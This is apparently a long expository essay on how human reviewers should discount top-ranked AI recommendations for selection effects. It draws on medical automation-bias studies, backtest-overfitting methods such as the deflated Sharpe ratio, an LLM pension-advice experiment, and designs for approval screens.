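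A count of accepted and rejected plans would have missed this. A reviewer who edits a top-ranked plan may be correcting an error, and the edited plan can be better than both the AI's plan and the reviewer's first idea. A few participants, most of whom had seen the single recommendation, wrote that the recommendation had made them think harder about the patient.

Showing doctors the AI's runners-up did not help here. Doctors given a shortlist chose one of its treatments more often, whether or not the advice was good, and some complained that the options contradicted one another. A shortlist shows that the AI rated other treatments almost as highly as its first choice, but not how unreliable the estimates behind all these ratings are.

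Because doctors chose from a grid of 14 to 16 treatments, they could tell that the AI had picked its recommendation from many. The researchers didn't ask the doctors to estimate the patient's chance of survival with the recommended treatment, so a doctor who chose it may have expected the full benefit that the AI predicted or hardly any.

### Radiotherapy plans in simulation and in practice

Most of these decisions had no consequences for a patient. McIntosh and colleagues, in *Clinical integration of machine learning for curative-intent radiation treatment of patients with prostate cancer* (2021), compared doctors' choices in a simulation with their choices for real patients. For each patient, doctors saw one radiotherapy plan made by an AI and one made by a human planner, without knowing which was which. The simulation used the cases of 50 past patients. In the next phase, 50 new patients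 received whichever plan the doctor chose.

| | Simulation | Real patients |
|---|---|---|
| AI plans judged acceptable | 92% | 86% |
| AI plans chosen over the human plan | 83% | 61% |

Doctors in the second phase still found most of the AI's plans good enough to use, at about the same rate as before, but they preferred them less often. These two judgments correspond to the approval and ranking questions in the warehouse case.

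The fall can't be a discount for selection, because doctors judged the plans themselves and had no AI score to correct. It can't be algorithm aversion either, unless they could guess which plan came from the AI. Higher stakes may have led them to examine the plans more closely or to prefer features typical of human planning. The patients also differed between the phases, and with only 50 in each, the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, the result is a reason for caution about simulated approvals, because doctors' preferences shifted by about 22 percentage points even though what they knew about the plans' source hadn't changed.

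### Too little weight and too much in diagnosis

In diagnosis, an AI usually estimates how likely each disease is. Researchers can check a diagnosis more easily than a sepsis dose, so they can tell whether doctors gave the AI's advice too little or too much weight.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues ran an experiment with professional radiologists. Showing radiologists the AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, but giving them more information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own observations, although both drew on the same evidence.

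These two mistakes partly offset each other. Suppose 20% of patients have a disease, which is odds of 1 to 4. A radiologist sees a shadow on the X-ray that multiplies the odds by four, making the probability 50%. The AI also reports evidence that, on its own, would multiply the odds by four. If that evidence is new, the probability rises to 80%. If it comes entirely from the same shadow, the probability should stay at 50%. A radiologist who treats the evidence as new but gives it only half its proper strength doubles the odds and arrives at 67%, which is too low if the evidence is new and too high if it comes from the shadow. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would therefore improve their estimates when its evidence is new, but worsen them when it isn't.

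Other experiments have found *automation bias*, in which people follow a system's recommendation when their own evidence should have led them to a different decision. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
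|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped radiologists resist wrong suggestions, but even the most experienced group was right less than half the time when given one. General practitioners may be even more vulnerable. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study in which only 10% of 50 GPs correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem.

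Training people to use AI may not remove the problem. Sivaraman and colleagues cite a 2026 randomized trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, as evidence that clinicians often use AI poorly. All the participants in that trial had been trained to use AI.

Doctors can both underweight AI advice and make errors by following it, because underweighting is an average over all cases, while automation bias concerns only those in which the advice is wrong. A doctor who always gives the AI a weight of 0.4 will gain too little from it when it is right and lose accuracy when it is wrong. Balakrishnan and colleagues found this constant weighting in demand forecasts.

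### Predictions that the AI withheld

If wrong predictions mislead doctors, a developer could have the AI withhold the predictions most likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 clinicians who treat patients with acute respiratory failure. The condition has three common causes (pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease), and a patient can have any combination of them. The AI scored each cause from 0 to 100.

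Each clinician first treated three patients without AI. For the next six patients, some clinicians saw all of the AI's scores, while others saw a message in place of the wrong scores, saying that the model deferred to the clinician. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold, which no hospital could do. They also withheld a few correct scores to imitate an imperfect filter. The table covers only the conditions whose scores the filter would withhold.

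| | No AI | Mostly wrong scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the scores removed the increase in unneeded treatment, but clinicians still missed needed treatment as often as when they saw wrong scores, so they did not return to the decisions they would have made alone. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some took a missing score as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, or that the causes with visible scores came to mind more easily. All the clinicians had ticked a box confirming that a withheld score was not evidence for or against the condition.

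In an exploratory comparison, clinicians who had used decision-support tools before regained all of their lost accuracy when the AI did not show its scores, while first-time users regained only a quarter of theirs. The experienced group also included more physicians, so experience may not be the cause.

This is a different kind of selection, because the filter chose scores for being right rather than high. It resembles Enke's experiment, in which participants knew the rule for hiding numbers but often failed to use it. The clinicians also knew that some scores were missing, but the gaps still affected their decisions. A warehouse system that hides its less reliable plans could have a similar effect if reviewers take an option's absence as evidence against it.

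### Trust in the AI and allowance for selection

The table sets out what each experiment can say about selection.

| Experiment | How the advice was chosen | What doctors could tell about the choice | Whether their response varied with its quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Clinician doses on a computer | Highest estimated value of up to 25 treatments | The winning doses, without the alternatives' values | Not measurable, as the right dose is unknown |
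| Simulated ward | Written by researchers | A statement of its supposed lead over the alternatives | Yes, for extreme doses |
| Complex sepsis cases | Lowest estimated death rate of 12 treatments | That there were many alternatives | Not in accepting it outright, but in adjusting it |
| Radiotherapy | One AI plan beside one human plan | Nothing, as the plans were unlabelled | Not tested |
| Mammography | One suggested rating, sometimes deliberately wrong | Nothing about rival suggestions | Partly, and more so with experience |
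| Respiratory failure | All scores, or only those that passed a filter | That the AI had withheld some scores | Wrong scores still reduced accuracy |

Only the two sepsis experiments with real AI recommendations used advice that the AI had ranked first among many options. In both, doctors moved towards the advice, so they gave it some weight. Neither experiment compared a top-ranked recommendation with one chosen at random, or told some doctors that the AI had considered two treatments and others that it had considered twelve.

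A doctor's choice of treatment also reveals little about the benefit they expect. In the example with five equally good treatments, a doctor who believes the AI's figure expects a 10% risk of death, and one who fully corrects it expects 20%. Both may choose the recommended treatment, since it is no worse than the others. An experiment that records only their choice can't distinguish them. The difference in expected risk matters when the treatment has side effects, or when the doctor has to tell a family what to expect.

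## Evidence from financial decision support

Investors have more practice than doctors at discounting selected results. Someone who designs a trading strategy usually tries many versions on past prices and presents the best, and experienced buyers know this. *Backtesting* (Harvey and Liu, 2015) says that buyers commonly halve the reported performance. Researchers have since worked out formulas that base the cut on how many strategies the designer tried. A bank customer who gets one recommendation from an AI usually has neither the rule of thumb nor the formulas.

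### The best of many worthless strategies

A *backtest* calculates what a strategy would have earned in the past. One popular strategy holds a share whenever its average price over the last few days is above its average over a longer period. The designer chooses both periods, and each pair is a separate candidate. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) point out in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* that a computer can easily find the pair with the best backtest.

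The usual score is the *Sharpe ratio*, which measures return per unit of risk. It divides the average excess return (the return above what a safe asset such as a government note pays) by the standard deviation of those returns, and converts the result to a yearly figure:

$$\text{Sharpe ratio} = \frac{\text{average excess return}}{\text{standard deviation of excess returns}} \times \sqrt{\text{number of returns per year}}$$

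A strategy that earns an average of 0.43% a month, with a standard deviation of 3.47%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.43.

A worthless strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but its backtest will show something higher or lower by chance. With *y* years of data, the standard deviation of this error is about 1/√*y*, which is 0.45 for five years. The best of *N* independent worthless strategies therefore has an average Sharpe ratio of

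$$\frac{e_N}{\sqrt{y}}$$

where *e*<sub>N</sub> is again the average of the highest of *N* draws from a standard bell curve. For 45 strategies *e*<sub>N</sub> is 2.21, and dividing by √5 gives 0.99. Bailey and colleagues use an approximation that gives 1.00. They conclude that a researcher with five years of data should try no more than 45 independent versions, because a larger search will almost always turn up a worthless strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1. With two years of data, seven versions are enough.

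By the same formula, a researcher who tries 1,000 versions needs about 10.5 years of prices to keep the best worthless strategy down to an average of 1, and one who tries a million needs about 24 years. Computing power can increase the number of trials far faster than markets produce new data.

Bailey and colleagues demonstrated the problem on about four years of random daily prices. They searched 8,800 monthly trading rules for the best one, varying the day of entry, the holding period, the loss at which to sell, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a standard test that ignored the search gave a chance of under 1% that it was worthless. If all 8,800 rules had been independent, the best would have had a ratio of about 1.9 on average. The actual ratio was lower, typical of the best of about 100 independent rules, probably because many of the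 8,800 made nearly the same trades.

An investor who sees only the winning strategy can't make this calculation. Bailey and colleagues compare hidden trials to an old fraud. A manager emails 10,240 people, telling half of them that the market will rise next month and the other half that it will fall. Each month the manager drops everyone who got the wrong forecast and splits the rest in the same way. After ten months, ten people have received ten correct forecasts, and they may be willing to hand over their savings. Investors are in much the same position when an honest researcher forgets to mention failed backtests.

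In purely random data, the strategy with the best backtest later performs at the average. Bailey and colleagues also describe cases in which it does worse. They adjusted random price series so that every series had the same average return over the whole period. A series that beat the others in the first half then had to do worse in the second, so the strategy with the best backtest went on to perform poorly. They found the same pattern when prices tended to return to their usual level. In these cases, even cutting the strategy's Sharpe ratio to zero would overstate its later performance.

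### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turned the comparison with worthless strategies into a test. Its inputs are the winner's Sharpe ratio, the number of returns in the backtest, the number of independent trials, the spread of Sharpe ratios across those trials, and the skewness and kurtosis of the returns. *Skewness* is negative when large losses are more common than large gains, and *kurtosis* is high when extreme returns in either direction are common.

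The analyst first works out how well the best of *N* worthless strategies would do by luck. If *V* is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across all the trials, this benchmark is

$$SR_0 = \sqrt{V}\left[(1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right) + \gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right)\right]$$

The part in square brackets approximates *e*<sub>N</sub>. Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, γ is about 0.577 and *e* is about 2.718.

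The analyst then measures how far the winner's Sharpe ratio, *SR*, lies above the benchmark, in units of its own standard error:

$$\text{deflated Sharpe ratio} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(SR - SR_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1 - \gamma_3 SR + \frac{\gamma_4 - 1}{4}SR^2}}\right)$$

*T* is the number of returns, γ<sub>3</sub> is their skewness and γ<sub>4</sub> is their kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve. Both Sharpe ratios have to be per period, so an analyst with daily returns divides the yearly figures by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year.

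The deflated Sharpe ratio is, despite its name, a probability. It is the chance that a strategy whose true Sharpe ratio equalled the luck benchmark would have had a worse backtest than the winner did. Analysts often require a value of at least 0.95.

For example, suppose the winner has a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years of daily returns. In the table, the trials have a standard deviation of 0.45 unless the row gives another figure, and returns follow a bell curve except in the third row.

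| Search behind the winner | Luck benchmark (yearly) | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One strategy | 0 | over 0.999 |
| 45 strategies | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 45 strategies, with occasional large losses (skewness −3, kurtosis 30) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 45 strategies, with a standard deviation of 0.60 | 1.34 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 strategies | 1.46 | 0.54 |

The same backtest is overwhelming evidence if the designer tried one strategy and almost no evidence if the designer tried 1,000.

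The fourth row shows a limitation of the deflated Sharpe ratio. A wider spread raises the benchmark because the best of a more varied set tends to be higher, as *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018) illustrates with a chart. But luck alone produces a standard deviation of only 0.45 in five years of data. If the trials have a standard deviation of 0.60, some of the strategies are probably better than others, which is a reason to trust the winner more. Shrinking the winner's Sharpe ratio towards zero would give an estimate of about 0.67 in that case, and zero if the standard deviation were 0.45. The deflated Sharpe ratio instead falls as the spread widens, because it is calculated as if the whole spread were due to luck.

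The number of independent trials is also hard to establish. A strategy that sells after 20 days and one that sells after 21 are almost the same trial, so analysts group strategies with similar returns and count the groups. This works only if the designer recorded every backtest. Bailey and colleagues write that researchers almost never report the number of trials, and that nobody can assess a backtest without it. AI approval screens usually omit the number of trials too.

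### Harvey and Liu's haircut

Investors often want a reduced Sharpe ratio instead of a probability, because they can compare the ratio with those of other investments. Harvey and Liu calculate one by finding the Sharpe ratio that would be equally convincing if the researcher had run only one test.

They start with the *p-value*, the chance that a worthless strategy would do at least as well in a single test. If *N* tests are independent, the chance that at least one worthless strategy does that well is

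$$p_N = 1 - (1 - p)^N$$

They then find the Sharpe ratio that would have the adjusted *p*-value, *p*<sub>N</sub>, in a single test. The *haircut* is the percentage difference between this ratio and the original. For example, a Sharpe ratio of 0.75 over 20 years has a *p*-value of 0.0008. If the researcher tried 200 strategies, the adjusted *p*-value is 0.15, which corresponds to a Sharpe ratio of 0.32 and a haircut of about 60%.

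Harvey and Liu applied the formula to three well-known strategies. One buys shares that are cheap relative to earnings, another buys recent winners, and the third, called betting against beta, exploits distortions that Harvey and Liu attribute to limits on borrowing.

| Strategy | Original Sharpe ratio | Haircut, 10 tests | Haircut, 50 tests | Haircut, 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap shares | 0.43 | 27% | 50% | 62% |
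| Recent winners | 0.67 | 11% | 19% | 23% |
| Betting against beta | 0.78 | 5% | 8% | 9% |

Harvey and Liu therefore call the flat 50% haircut a serious mistake. In their wider calculations, the haircut was almost always above 50% for Sharpe ratios below 0.4 and at most 25% for those above 1.0. A weak result could easily be the luckiest of many worthless strategies, but luck seldom produces a very strong result. Ordinary shrinkage reduces all equally precise estimates by the same proportion if the prior is a bell curve centred on zero. If the prior is that most strategies are worthless and a few are good, it reduces weak results by a larger proportion than strong ones, much as Harvey and Liu's method does.

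The haircut depends on the length of the backtest as well as the Sharpe ratio. The figures for betting against beta imply about 87 years of data, which is one reason its haircut is so small. The strategy in the earlier example had almost the same Sharpe ratio, 0.75, but only 20 years of data, and adjusting for 100 tests would have cut that ratio by almost half.

An investor can instead raise the minimum return required of a strategy. Suppose a strategy has 20 years of monthly returns and a yearly standard deviation of 10%. To pass a single test at the usual 5% level, it must have earned 4.4% a year. After 300 tests, the minimum under Harvey and Liu's preferred method is 7.4%.

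That method depends on which mistakes an investor most wants to avoid. Harvey and Liu give an example with six strategies, five of which pass the 5% test individually. The strictest correction, Bonferroni's, multiplies each *p*-value by six and leaves one that passes. Holm's, which also limits the chance of even one false discovery, leaves two. A third limits the expected share of false discoveries among the strategies that pass and leaves four. Harvey and Liu recommend the third for investors, who can tolerate a few bad strategies among many good ones. A reviewer deciding on one large, irreversible plan might prefer a stricter rule.

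The haircut does not forecast how a strategy will perform. A strategy that was the only one tested gets no haircut, although its backtest may have been lucky and shrinkage would lower the estimate of its performance. The investor also has to guess the number of tests. Harvey and Liu want that number to include other people's searches through the same market history. They cite at least 316 published factors proposed to explain share returns, and many more attempts probably failed and were never published.

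Testing the winner on later data would avoid much of this guesswork, but Harvey and Liu doubt that data held back from a historical backtest are really unseen. A researcher whose strategy fails on those data can revise it and try again, and every researcher already knows roughly what happened in the economy during that period. Bailey and colleagues praise two researchers who announced a strategy at a conference and promised to publish its results six months later, using prices from after the announcement.

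### How far performance falls

The fall from backtest to real trading can be much larger than 50%. In *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies*, Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez (2016) studied 215 strategies that investment banks had developed and promoted, and found a median fall in the Sharpe ratio of 73%. LeCompte, in *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products*, gives the median ratios as 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 in live trading between 2005 and 2015. According to Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017), the researchers chose the 215 from a database of about 3,000 because they had enough data, so the figures may not represent every product the banks sold.

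Strategies that banks later withdrew did even worse, with a fall of 90%, according to *Banks shelving alternative beta products at increasing pace*, a Risk.net article. The article also reports that investors typically allow for a fall of 50%. An investor who halved a Sharpe ratio of 1.20 would have expected 0.60, about twice what the median strategy in the 2016 study delivered.

These results seem to conflict with Harvey and Liu's advice that a 50% haircut is too harsh for Sharpe ratios above 1. The backtests in the study averaged 10.7 years. For a Sharpe ratio of 1.20 over that period, the formula for independent tests gives a haircut of only about 40% after 200 tests. It would take several thousand tests to justify cutting the ratio to 0.31. The banks may have run that many, but selection is unlikely to be the only cause. A bank may also launch a strategy just after all strategies of that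 style have done well. Their backtests are then all inflated, and adjusting for the number of tests doesn't correct an error they share. Comparing the strategy with its rivals over the same years would help to reveal this error.

Research on published trading strategies gives a rough idea of how much selection contributes. In 2016, David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff examined 97 characteristics that academic papers had found to predict share returns. Returns from trading on them were 26% lower between the end of each paper's data and its publication, and 58% lower after publication. They reasoned that selection can explain at most the 26% drop, because investors who read a paper and copy its strategy also reduce returns after publication. The papers had passed academic review, so selection might be a larger problem in a bank's marketing material.

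In the same year, Thomas Wiecki and colleagues studied 888 algorithms from Quantopian, a website where people designed and tested their own trading strategies. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. The more backtests a designer had run on a strategy, the larger the gap between its backtested and later performance, as the theory predicts.

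The 2.5% reflects noise in the later Sharpe ratios as well as in the backtests, so it isn't the backtests' reliability. Some algorithms had only about six months of later data, and a Sharpe ratio measured over six months has an error with a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the algorithms' true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, even a perfect forecast of them would explain only about a ninth of the variation over six months. As with an AI's scores, the right discount comes from the slope of a line, here one predicting later Sharpe ratios from backtested ones.

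### Strategies from language models

A language model can write and revise trading strategies far faster than a human researcher, so the number of trials can be very large. It can also make a backtest misleading in a way that counting trials doesn't reveal. A model trained on news about the test period may favour a company because the training data included the company's later success. This could improve the backtest results of every strategy the model proposes, but it won't help when they trade on future prices.

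In 2025, Weixian Waylon Li and colleagues retested strategies in which language models decide when to buy and sell shares. Earlier tests had often covered short periods and few shares. When the strategies were tested over two decades and more than 100 shares, the advantages reported earlier shrank substantially. The models traded too cautiously when markets rose and too aggressively when they fell. Because the models made the trading decisions themselves, the study doesn't show how far performance would fall for a rule picked as the best of thousands that a model had written. Newer models may also trade better.

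### Two AI portfolios in a Korean pension experiment

Ordinary savers seldom see a backtest or a count of trials. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how these savers respond to a single AI recommendation. They recruited 400 employees in South Korea, aged 35 to 55, who bear the investment risk in their workplace pensions.

Each participant divided an imaginary pension balance among eleven products, using a table of past returns and risk. They then saw an AI's suggested division next to their own and could revise theirs. They received a bonus of 500 to 30,000 won based on the simulated value of their final portfolio at age 60, so both return and risk affected the payment.

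In spring 2024, the researchers generated two recommendations from the same product table, and they randomly assigned each participant to one of them. GPT-4 Turbo's recommendation was aggressive, with 60% in the five riskiest products, while GPT-4o's was conservative, with 20%. Participants knew that the advice came from an AI but not which model produced it. Half of them also saw a short paragraph explaining the recommendation.

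To measure the effect, Choi and colleagues placed every portfolio on a line between the two recommendations. If *A* is the aggressive portfolio, *C* is the conservative one and *P* is a participant's portfolio, each written as a list of eleven percentages, then the position of *P* is

$$\text{position} = \frac{(A - C)\cdot(P - C)}{(A - C)\cdot(A - C)}$$

The dot means multiplying the two lists' entries for each product and adding the results. The conservative portfolio has a position of 0 and the aggressive one a position of 1. The two groups would have ended up 1 apart if everyone had copied the advice, and level on average if everyone had ignored it.

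After adjusting for participants' starting points, the groups ended up 0.37 apart (uncertainty range 0.30 to 0.43), so about 37% of the difference between the recommendations carried over into people's portfolios. The table shows the effect on the investments they held.

| | Aggressive minus conservative recommendation | Resulting difference between participants |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly return | 3.1 points | 1.2 points |
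| Standard deviation of returns | 6.3 points | 2.1 points |
| Share in the five riskiest products | 40 points | 13.7 points |
| Number of products held | −3 | −0.8 |

The advice changed how much risk people took, but the two groups' Sharpe ratios did not differ detectably.

Of the 400 participants, 81% revised their portfolios, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation. On average, those who revised moved about halfway to it. With participants who changed nothing counted as zero, the average weight on advice was 0.41, close to the 0.39 in experiments where people estimate a single number. Changes that the AI had not suggested accounted for nearly half of the average revision, measured by its squared length.

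The explanations had no detectable effect. Pass-through was 41% with an explanation and 32% without one, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect, and its results are compatible with anything from a slight decrease to an increase of about 22 points. The results do not support the idea that people hold back mainly because they can't see an adviser's reasons, though the explanations were brief and general.

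Overconfidence may have kept some participants from moving closer to the AI's recommendation. After the task, 27% said that their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the AI's, but the researchers calculated that only 3% had such a portfolio. Participants who wrongly believed this changed their portfolios about as much as the others did, but moved only 14% of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26% for the others. They were asked after they had decided, so some may have been justifying their choice.

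### What the experiment can say about selection

Choi and colleagues asked each model the same question 100 times and used its most common answer as the recommendation, regardless of score. GPT-4 Turbo gave its most common answer 32 times and GPT-4o only 16 times. Participants saw one portfolio and could not have known that the same model usually gave a different answer.

Selection could still have affected the aggressive portfolio, because it put half the money into the two products with the highest three-year returns. The best product had earned about 10% a year with a yearly standard deviation of 21%. An average over three such years has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so luck could explain much of its lead. A real saver should expect a lower return from that product than the table showed.

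In the experiment, though, the simulation that set the bonus used the returns in the table as the true averages. A participant who discounted the best past performers would have been right about a real pension but too pessimistic about the bonus. The researchers did not ask participants what return they expected, so we can't tell from the 37% whether anyone applied this discount. We also can't tell whether people gave the advice too little weight overall, because the right amount of risk depends on the person.

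### Bankers and loan officers in the loop

Real customers may respond differently when a person is responsible for the advice. In a field experiment published in 2026, Yang, Bauer and colleagues worked with a large European savings bank, whose customers received advice before a series of yes-or-no investment decisions. Some of the advice came from an AI alone, and some from an AI together with a human banker who had the final say.

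The bankers' involvement did not make the advice worse. Customers followed the joint advice more often than advice from the AI alone, especially for riskier investments, and were better off as a result. Yang and colleagues found little sign that customers thought the banker had improved the advice, and they attribute the effect largely to the emotional appeal of human involvement. Customers who respond to that appeal would probably follow a joint recommendation just as readily if it had ranked first among 1,000 candidates by luck.

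Loan officers who can override an algorithm act more like the warehouse reviewer, but a lender's records may not show whether their overrides help. Suppose an algorithm approves 1,000 applicants and the officers turn down 100 of them. The lender learns how many of the other 900 repay, but not how many of the 100 would have. If 5% of the 900 default, the officers may have caught the worst risks or turned away 100 good customers. The lender could find out by granting a random sample of the vetoed loans, though some of those borrowers would default. When officers approve applicants whom the algorithm rejected, the lender does see the results, so its records can show much more about these overrides than about vetoes.

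### Formal discounts and ordinary caution

Professional investors who discount a backtest have some advantages over these customers. They compare many strategies of the same kind, can ask how many versions the designer tried, and eventually learn from live trading how wrong a backtest was. But the customary 50% cut is the same whether the designer tried seven strategies or 7,000. Professionals also don't apply such discounts everywhere. In Koehler and Mercer's experiment, they took selectively advertised fund results at face value.

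A professional's haircut lowers the expected performance of whatever strategy the seller presents, whereas the pension savers' caution kept them close to their own first portfolios. A saver who began with the aggressive portfolio, received the conservative recommendation and gave it a weight of 0.41 would keep 59% of the original difference in risk. If the saver had chosen the aggressive portfolio for its high past returns, giving the AI little weight would preserve an overestimate that had nothing to do with the AI.

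## Ways to bring reviewers closer to the right discount

Reviewers don't reliably allow for selection without help, and ordinary caution towards AI is a poor substitute. An organisation can try to help by changing what reviewers read on the approval screen, what they must do before they approve, or how much testing a plan gets. The easiest change is to add a warning.

### Warnings

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires advertisements for American mutual funds to state that past performance does not guarantee future results. In *Fooled by Success*, Johnson, Tellis and VanBergen (2021) ran seven experiments on whether such warnings work.

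In the first, 167 people compared two invented funds with the same average return, one of which had risen steadily for 4, 7 or 11 quarters. The longer the rise, the more people preferred that fund, and the SEC's warning made no difference. Of those shown the warning, 81% recognised it afterwards, but people tended to interpret it as meaning that past performance is a helpful though uncertain guide (average agreement 7.0 out of 9) rather than irrelevant (4.3).

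Moving the warning to the top of the advertisement didn't help, but stronger wording did. The new version cited scientific research as showing that funds "cannot perform any better than luck" and called their past performance irrelevant. People's stated likelihood of buying fell from 6.6 to 5.7 on a nine-point scale. It fell by a similar amount among 86 university staff, most of whom had retirement plans.

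In another experiment, the strong warning removed people's preference for a fund with eight good quarters over one with four. But when they divided an imaginary $1,000 between the two funds, they still put $541 into the one with the longer record. Under the SEC's wording they put in $604, and the difference between the two amounts could be due to chance. Johnson and colleagues also found signs that the strong warning works less well as the record gets longer.

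Like the SEC's wording, the usual notice that AI can make mistakes is true but doesn't indicate how much to discount. The strong wording would be wrong for the warehouse because it implies a reliability of zero. A reviewer who believed it would expect every plan to save 100, including one that scored 230 and should save about 165. A more useful warning would state the size of the correction, for example that plans scoring about 180 have saved about 140 on average. In one of the fund experiments, the strong warning lowered people's expectations of a fund's future performance, but none of the warnings included the size of the discount.

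### Showing the alternatives

An approval screen could also show how many plans the AI scored, how widely the scores varied and what the runners-up were. Reviewers could use the number of plans to check whether a flat percentage discount still fits the search, and the spread of the scores to help estimate reliability if they know the size of the errors. The runners-up may include a safer plan.

But a reviewer has to know what to do with this information. Seeing 19 lower scores could even make the winner look more impressive.

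*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) tested a related kind of display. Virk and Liu first asked ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development to find faults in an AI's analyses of sales data. A highlighted note on every task said that the AI often made mistakes, and the three best performers earned a bonus worth 75% of their basic pay. Participants still missed serious faults, and no fault was obvious to all of them. Most didn't notice that an explanation of sudden sales peaks had ignored holidays, an omission that takes knowledge of marketing rather than statistics to spot. They found explicit errors more often than omissions.

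In a second survey, 18 people saw the analyses laid out in numbered steps. For half of the tasks, each step also came with two alternatives to what the AI had done. On four tasks, participants found the most faults when they saw the alternatives, but on three others they did better with the steps alone. One analysis was meant to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but had tried only $1,000. Eight of the nine people who saw only the steps noticed this, compared with four of the nine who also saw alternatives.

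Virk and Liu suggest that the technical alternatives may have overwhelmed people when the actual fault was simple. Each comparison had only nine people, so the results could easily change in a larger study. Still, they suggest that a warehouse screen should describe the runners-up in terms a manager can judge, such as cost, disruption and which aisles would close, rather than as competing forecasting methods.

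### Choosing from a shortlist

A shortlist goes further, because the reviewer makes the final choice. In *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (2023), Kate Donahue and two colleagues model an algorithm that ranks all the options and shows the top few to a person, who picks the one they rank highest. They prove that if the person and the algorithm are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, showing exactly two options gives a better chance of picking the best one than letting the algorithm choose.

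The person can change the outcome by wrongly switching to the algorithm's second option when the first is best, or by rightly switching to it when the second is best. The proof matches each harmful switch with a helpful one that is at least as likely, and shows that the helpful ones are more likely overall.

Whether a shortlist helps depends on how independent the person's ordering is of the algorithm's. People tend to favour whatever is at the top of a list, and Donahue reports that if the person's ordering follows the algorithm's completely, no shortlist can make the two together do better than each would alone. A gain is also harder to achieve when the algorithm is more accurate than the person. These results come from theory and simulation. In the sepsis experiment with real doctors, a shortlist was not clearly better than no advice.

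In the warehouse, the two highest scores among 20 plans average 179 and 160, but the plans with those scores save only about 140 and 130. Suppose the reviewer estimates both plans' savings without seeing the scores, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 30, and picks the plan with the higher estimate. The chosen plan then saves 142 on average, slightly more than the AI's first choice. If the reviewer's errors are twice as large, the chosen plan saves 139 on average, so choosing from the shortlist is no better than taking the AI's first choice.

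The shortlist also adds a second round of selection. In the first case, the reviewer's own estimate of the chosen plan averages 156, which is above the hurdle of 150, even though the plan saves only 142. A shortlist can therefore lead reviewers to a slightly better plan but make their decision about whether to carry it out worse.

### Correcting the score before the reviewer sees it

The AI's developer could shrink the score and display 140 instead of 179. This spares the reviewer the calculation, but the reviewer may discount the corrected number again. Suppose a plan scores 230, so its best estimate is 165 and the reviewer should approve it. A reviewer who sees 165, assumes it is uncorrected and halves its lead over a typical plan will get about 133 and reject the plan.

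Even a reviewer who has never heard of selection may give the corrected score too little weight. Suppose the reviewer's own estimate for this plan is 120, with errors that have a standard deviation of 60. The corrected score already includes what is known about typical plans, so it should get a weight of about 0.9, which makes the best estimate 160. If the reviewer gives it a weight of 0.4, as people in experiments tend to do, the result is 138 and the reviewer rejects a good plan. The same weight on the uncorrected score of 230 gives 164, which is nearly right only because the low weight offsets the missing correction.

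A corrected score therefore needs a label showing how much has already been subtracted. The screen could show both figures, with a note that the lower one is the average saving from plans with this score. Reviewers would then need to see results that confirm this.

How people respond to a display can matter as much as its accuracy. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) asked people to make 25 imaginary hiring decisions with help from different algorithms. People decided better with recommendations designed to complement their own judgement than with the algorithm's best decisions. The most successful algorithm was designed on the assumption that people would follow it only when they were unsure. People who had its help did better than people alone or any algorithm alone.

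The experiment used recommendations to hire or not to hire, so it doesn't show how people would treat a corrected score. But it does support testing a display on reviewers before adopting it. If a developer found that reviewers were discounting scores that had already been corrected, the developer could change the label or train the reviewers. Inflating the scores to compensate would be a mistake, because reviewers differ and their habits change.

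### Asking for an estimate first, and for reasons

Before seeing the AI's score, a reviewer can write down how much they expect a plan to save. This keeps their estimate independent of the AI's, as the shortlist result requires. It also helps the organisation tell whether the reviewer is discounting the AI's score or is reluctant to move from their own estimate. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which people adopted an AI's suggestions more critically when the suggestions were delayed or had to be requested.

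Reviewers may stay too close to the estimate they wrote. A reviewer who starts at 170 will probably finish above 150 whether or not the plan is good. Asking first what plans of this kind usually save may help, because people leave that figure out when they simply average their own opinion with the AI's.

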